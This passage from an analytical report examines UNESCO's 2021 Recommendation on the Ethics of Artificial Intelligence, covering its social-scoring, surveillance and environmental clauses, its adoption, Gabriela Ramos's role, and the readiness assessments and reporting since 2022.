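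If Brussee is right, China gave up very little by agreeing that AI should not be used for social scoring, since its government had already tried something similar and decided against it. He also says that China's wider surveillance apparatus is real, and that the fascination with scores distracts from the people it targets. China would therefore have to change far more to comply with what the same sentence says about mass surveillance, and the missing definition is most useful there to a government that does not want to change.

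### The European Union's binding ban

The EU's AI Act contains a legal ban on social scoring, which Article 5 defines as evaluating or classifying people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The practice is illegal if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

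Lawyers could use this definition to argue about whether the welfare office's software is lawful, but the UNESCO text gives them no basis for that argument. Under the definition, a fraud score based on a claimant's earlier claims would probably be lawful if the consequences were proportionate, while one based on her parking fines or social media posts might well not be.

The EU's AI Act is narrower in other ways. It contains no general ban on mass surveillance. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Recommendation has no such exemption and is addressed to countries far beyond Europe. It therefore covers the security services that matter most for mass surveillance, but they can ignore it without legal consequences.

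### The environmental clauses

Paragraphs 17 and 18 set out environmental protection as a value. Everyone involved with an AI system, from its designers to its users, must comply with environmental law and should reduce the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. Most of this was already in the first draft, but negotiators made the environmental clauses firmer than the experts had. The rapporteur records no dispute about them.

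The bigger changes are in the policy chapter. The experts had asked only member states to assess the environmental impact of AI. Under paragraph 84, both member states and businesses should assess and reduce the impact of "AI systems and data infrastructures". The assessment should cover the whole life cycle, including carbon, energy and the extraction of raw materials. For the welfare office's software, that would mean counting the electricity used to train the model and score each claim, as well as the impact of mining the materials for its chips.

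Under paragraph 86, states should ensure that developers and users favour methods that need less data, energy and other resources. For example, an office should use a small statistical model if it detects fraud as well as a large language model does. There should also be evidence that the system will do what it is supposed to do, or safeguards that justify using it anyway. The experts' draft ended there. Member states added that if neither is available, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", which means holding back when serious harm is possible and the evidence is uncertain. They also added that where the environmental harm is disproportionate, "AI should not be used". The sentence on surveillance uses the same verb, so if UNESCO's press office was right to call that sentence a ban, the same description applies here.

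It would be hard to tell whether anyone had broken the rule on disproportionate environmental harm. The text does not specify what the harm must be disproportionate to, or who decides. It sets no threshold or method of measurement, and does not require anyone to publish results. The list in paragraph 84 is open-ended but does not mention water, which many data centres use for cooling. It is also unclear which government should count the emissions when a company in one country trains a model in a second and sells it to a welfare office in a third.

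The preference for efficient methods also does not address total energy use. A company can choose the most efficient method for every task and still use more electricity each year because it runs more tasks. The request in paragraph 84 to "reduce the environmental impact" could cover this growth, but without a baseline year, a company can claim a reduction by comparing its new model with a less efficient one that it never built. Paragraph 85 encourages states to create incentives for AI that predicts climate-related problems, detects pollution or speeds up the adoption of sustainable energy. These may be good uses, but they also consume energy, and the chapter has no method for weighing their benefits against that consumption.

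Figures on energy use are most likely to appear in an Ethical Impact Assessment. A welfare office that followed the text closely would have to find out how much energy a piece of software uses before buying it, probably by asking the supplier. The office could then withhold the figure if it decided that publication was not "appropriate".

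## Adoption in November 2021, Ramos's part and what followed

The General Conference still had to agree to the text that the Special Committee approved in June 2021. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 14 September, presented it to the conference's 41st session, which ran from 9 to 24 November. Such a draft normally goes first to one of the conference's specialist commissions and then to the plenary, where all member states decide. The plenary adopted the Recommendation on 23 November.

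### The last changes to the text

Almost all the differences between the June text and the one adopted in November are in grammar, punctuation and style, although member states could have reopened any paragraph. The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance is identical in both. In paragraph 81, on research cooperation, "other regions" became "other countries". In paragraph 4, "ethical impact assessment" is now in lower case. Russia had asked in June for the same change in paragraph 49, which kept its capitals.

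Two of the corrections slightly change the meaning. In June, paragraph 107 asked states to "cooperate with" researchers and companies that develop AI ethically. UNESCO's adopted version asks states to publicly promote "cooperation with" these researchers and companies, which states could do without cooperating themselves. Paragraph 99 asks states to assess how AI affects the owners of intellectual property "whose works are used" to develop and train it. The adopted version adds a comma before "whose", which, read strictly, implies that AI developers use the works of all such owners. There is no sign that any government asked for either change, and both look like copy-editing accidents.

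States adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, but a later account by the American Society of International Law gives the date as 25 November and calls the final text a "first draft". On the 25th, Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, presented the agreement to journalists in Paris. According to IPS, she recalled that many people had thought it extremely hard, if not impossible, to find common ground among 193 states.

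### Who agreed, and to what

No government signed or ratified anything in November 2021, and a delegation could join the consensus by staying silent. Some governments had studied the text and agreed to it, but 91 of the 193 member states had sent nobody to the formal negotiating sessions, and Russia had put on record that it might have difficulty implementing parts of the text. The UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) describes the member states as having "unanimously approved" the text and calls this "a worldwide commitment to responsible AI development", which suggests that all 193 governments had studied it and said yes.

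The consensus still has some value, because a government that let the text pass will find it harder to argue later that the principles are foreign to it, and campaigners in its country can quote them. But joining the consensus was also easy, because a state that disliked a clause could decide not to apply it.

The Recommendation was adopted by consensus by 193 states. The United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, was not among them. UNESCO's rapporteur lists it and the Holy See as the two non-member states that observed the negotiations. The United States rejoined in July 2023 as the 194th member, which is why some later accounts wrongly say that 194 states adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO has addressed it to 194 states since then.

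That number is about to change again. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave for a third time, having left at the end of 1984 and again at the end of 2018. Under UNESCO's Constitution a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year, in this case on 31 December 2026. In late September 2026 a Chinese news report on American withdrawals, 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had said it would leave. The United States is therefore still a member in early December 2026.

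Leaving changes little legally, since the main duty the American government escapes is reporting on what it has done. The practical loss may be larger because so many of the leading AI companies are American. The Recommendation offers guidance to companies directly, and paragraph 120 asks developers from countries with ethical standards for AI to respect those standards when exporting to countries without any. But it relies on governments to hold companies to this, and the American government, which is best placed to do so for many of the largest developers, will be outside UNESCO.

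### Gabriela Ramos's part

Gabriela Ramos became UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences in 2020. She did not start the process that led to the Recommendation, which the General Conference had mandated before she arrived, though biographical notes often credit her with having "spearheaded" the text. She had previously been the OECD's chief of staff and its sherpa to the G20, the official who prepares an organisation's part in the summits. She therefore knew from experience how a non-binding text can spread, since the G20 had drawn its own AI principles from an OECD recommendation in 2019.

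The official account of the negotiations, by UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos, refers to Ramos only by her title. It records two interventions by Ramos, both made at the meeting's request.

In June she defended UNESCO's role in impact and readiness assessments against Russia's objections, adding that the organisation had often helped interested states implement earlier standards. Her defence was reasonable but probably not decisive, because many member states had already disagreed with Russia.

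The other intervention concerned a list of organisations with which UNESCO would promote the Recommendation. Delegates wanted to delete the list, as they had deleted others. After asking Ramos for clarification, they decided to keep three of UNESCO's own bodies because these had a specific mandate in ethics. The three were COMEST, whose study had begun the process, and UNESCO's two bioethics committees. Geingos does not report what Ramos told the delegates. The change was small, but it gave these bodies a named part in promoting the text.

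Geingos gives most of the credit for the June session's progress to the method that the chair, Adam Al Mulla, proposed and the member states approved. She ends her report with a single sentence on the Secretariat, noting that the Assistant Director-General and her team supported members throughout. The cover note to UNESCO's first draft also describes the Assistant Director-General's work with the Expert Group as support.

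This is weaker evidence against the "spearheaded" version than it may seem. In reports of intergovernmental meetings, governments tend to get the credit and there is little about staff, because officials are supposed to serve the states, not lead them. A secretariat also does much of its work between meetings. Whoever supervised the Secretariat's revision of the draft in early 2021 had more opportunity to influence the wording than anyone making a speech in June. The Netherlands and Kuwait helped pay for the April session, and Japan for the June one. UNESCO staff presumably helped arrange this funding, but there is no public account of what Ramos herself decided or whom she persuaded.

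Ramos's statement on the adoption does not settle the question, because she talks about AI and not about the negotiations. She is quoted in *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, the Chinese edition of UNESCO's press release, as saying that decisions affecting millions of people should be fair, transparent and open to challenge.

Ramos led the staff work from 2020 and became one of the Recommendation's main public advocates, and in that sense she can fairly be said to have "spearheaded" it. The public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that she brokered the agreement between governments. The little there is points more to Al Mulla and to the delegates who withdrew their amendments.

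### Readiness assessments since 2022

On 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague, UNESCO launched both of the tools that Russia had questioned. The readiness assessment covers areas such as a country's laws, infrastructure, education and research. UNESCO says it uses the assessment to decide what kind of help each country needs, because countries are at different stages of AI development and their governments' capacities differ widely.

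Chile was the first country to complete a readiness assessment and publish the report. Índice Latam, a Latin American index of AI development, describes a four-phase process that took less than a year. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry. By the index's count, about 50 countries were using the method at the time, 14 of them in Latin America.

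More reports have followed. Bangladesh's appeared in November 2025, four years after the adoption. UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of one for Laos on 27 January 2026. India presented its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kazakhstan was only starting in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). A count of countries "using the method" can therefore include both a country that has just held an opening meeting and one that published its report years ago.

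The reports can contain findings that a government might not welcome. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), as summarised in the OECD's database of AI policies, notes that Cambodia is working on data protection and cybersecurity laws and on guidelines for AI ethics, but has no finalised national AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutions. Such findings are probably more useful to a ministry deciding what to do next than the Recommendation's long list of requests.

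Governments help to produce these assessments, though. India's ministry of electronics and information technology launched the Indian report jointly with UNESCO, and El Salvador's national AI agency cooperated on the Salvadoran one. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's strong legal structures for AI, including data protection and cybersecurity laws, make it a regional leader on readiness indicators. An agency that has worked on an assessment is more likely to act on its advice, but UNESCO also has a reason to be polite, since it can only assess governments that invite it. The praise for El Salvador also compares it favourably with its neighbours, even though member states removed the proposed comparative index of national policies in 2021.

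A readiness report also doesn't show that anyone in the country has assessed an actual AI system. A country could publish one and continue to buy software without checking its effects on people. The Ethical Impact Assessment matters more for people who have to deal with a welfare office or a hospital, but there is far less public information about how often authorities use it.

### Reports to UNESCO and evidence of effects

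States' own reports should eventually show more. UNESCO generally asks for them every four years, so the first round on AI ethics would have been due around 2025. UNESCO has already published its first consolidated report on what states have done in response to the Recommendation on Open Science, which the General Conference adopted at the same session in 2021. That report drew on submissions from 77 countries, about 40% of the membership, according to the Japanese library news service カレントアウェアネス・ポータル (*ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開*, 2025). No comparable figure for AI ethics is widely available, so it is unclear how many governments have reported or what they wrote. If the response was similar, more than half of the states asked would not have reported.

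Most of the figures UNESCO publicises measure activity. In its review of 2024, UNESCO counts 60 member states that it assisted in "integrating the principles" of the Recommendation into national law and policy. That is nearly a third of the membership, a respectable number for a voluntary text after three years. But it does not show how many of these states changed a law, or whether any of those laws then changed how an authority used AI.

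Attendance at UNESCO's forums is even weaker evidence. The 2025 forum drew more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum*. This shows that interest in the subject has lasted, but people attend conferences on AI ethics for many reasons, and some participants probably came for commercial ones.

Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that 31% of companies in UNESCO's study claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. The study also found that companies were sidelining human rights and environmental impacts when managing AI risks. These findings make it hard to argue that businesses have widely adopted the Recommendation's principles. They cannot establish that the Recommendation failed, because they cover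 one period and do not show whether companies behaved better or worse before 2021. UNESCO also has an interest in the findings, because it offers companies a tool for comparing their practices with the Recommendation.

There appears to be no independent study that isolates the Recommendation's effect on national law or policy, and such a study would be difficult to do well. If Cambodia adopted a national AI strategy that included several of UNESCO's principles, for example, the readiness assessment might have prompted it, but so might the EU's AI Act or the talks on AI governance that Cambodia takes part in within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. A researcher would need drafts from before and after the assessment, or officials willing to explain where a clause came from. Comparing Cambodia with similar countries that had no assessment would also help, although governments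 that volunteer for one are probably already more interested in regulating AI.

Paragraph 131 of the Recommendation already addresses part of this problem by proposing that UNESCO develop a method for evaluating AI ethics policies before and after they take effect. The method would be separate from the two tools launched in Prague and would come closer than either to measuring results.

UNESCO and Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, as saying that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, called for common principles that each country would adapt to its own priorities and cultural context. Most governments could agree with that, and under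 the Recommendation they should take local customs into account. But paragraph 65 also gives human rights precedence, in a clause that Iran and Russia tried to delete in 2021. Alghamdi's proposal doesn't settle what a country should do when its customs conflict with those rights.
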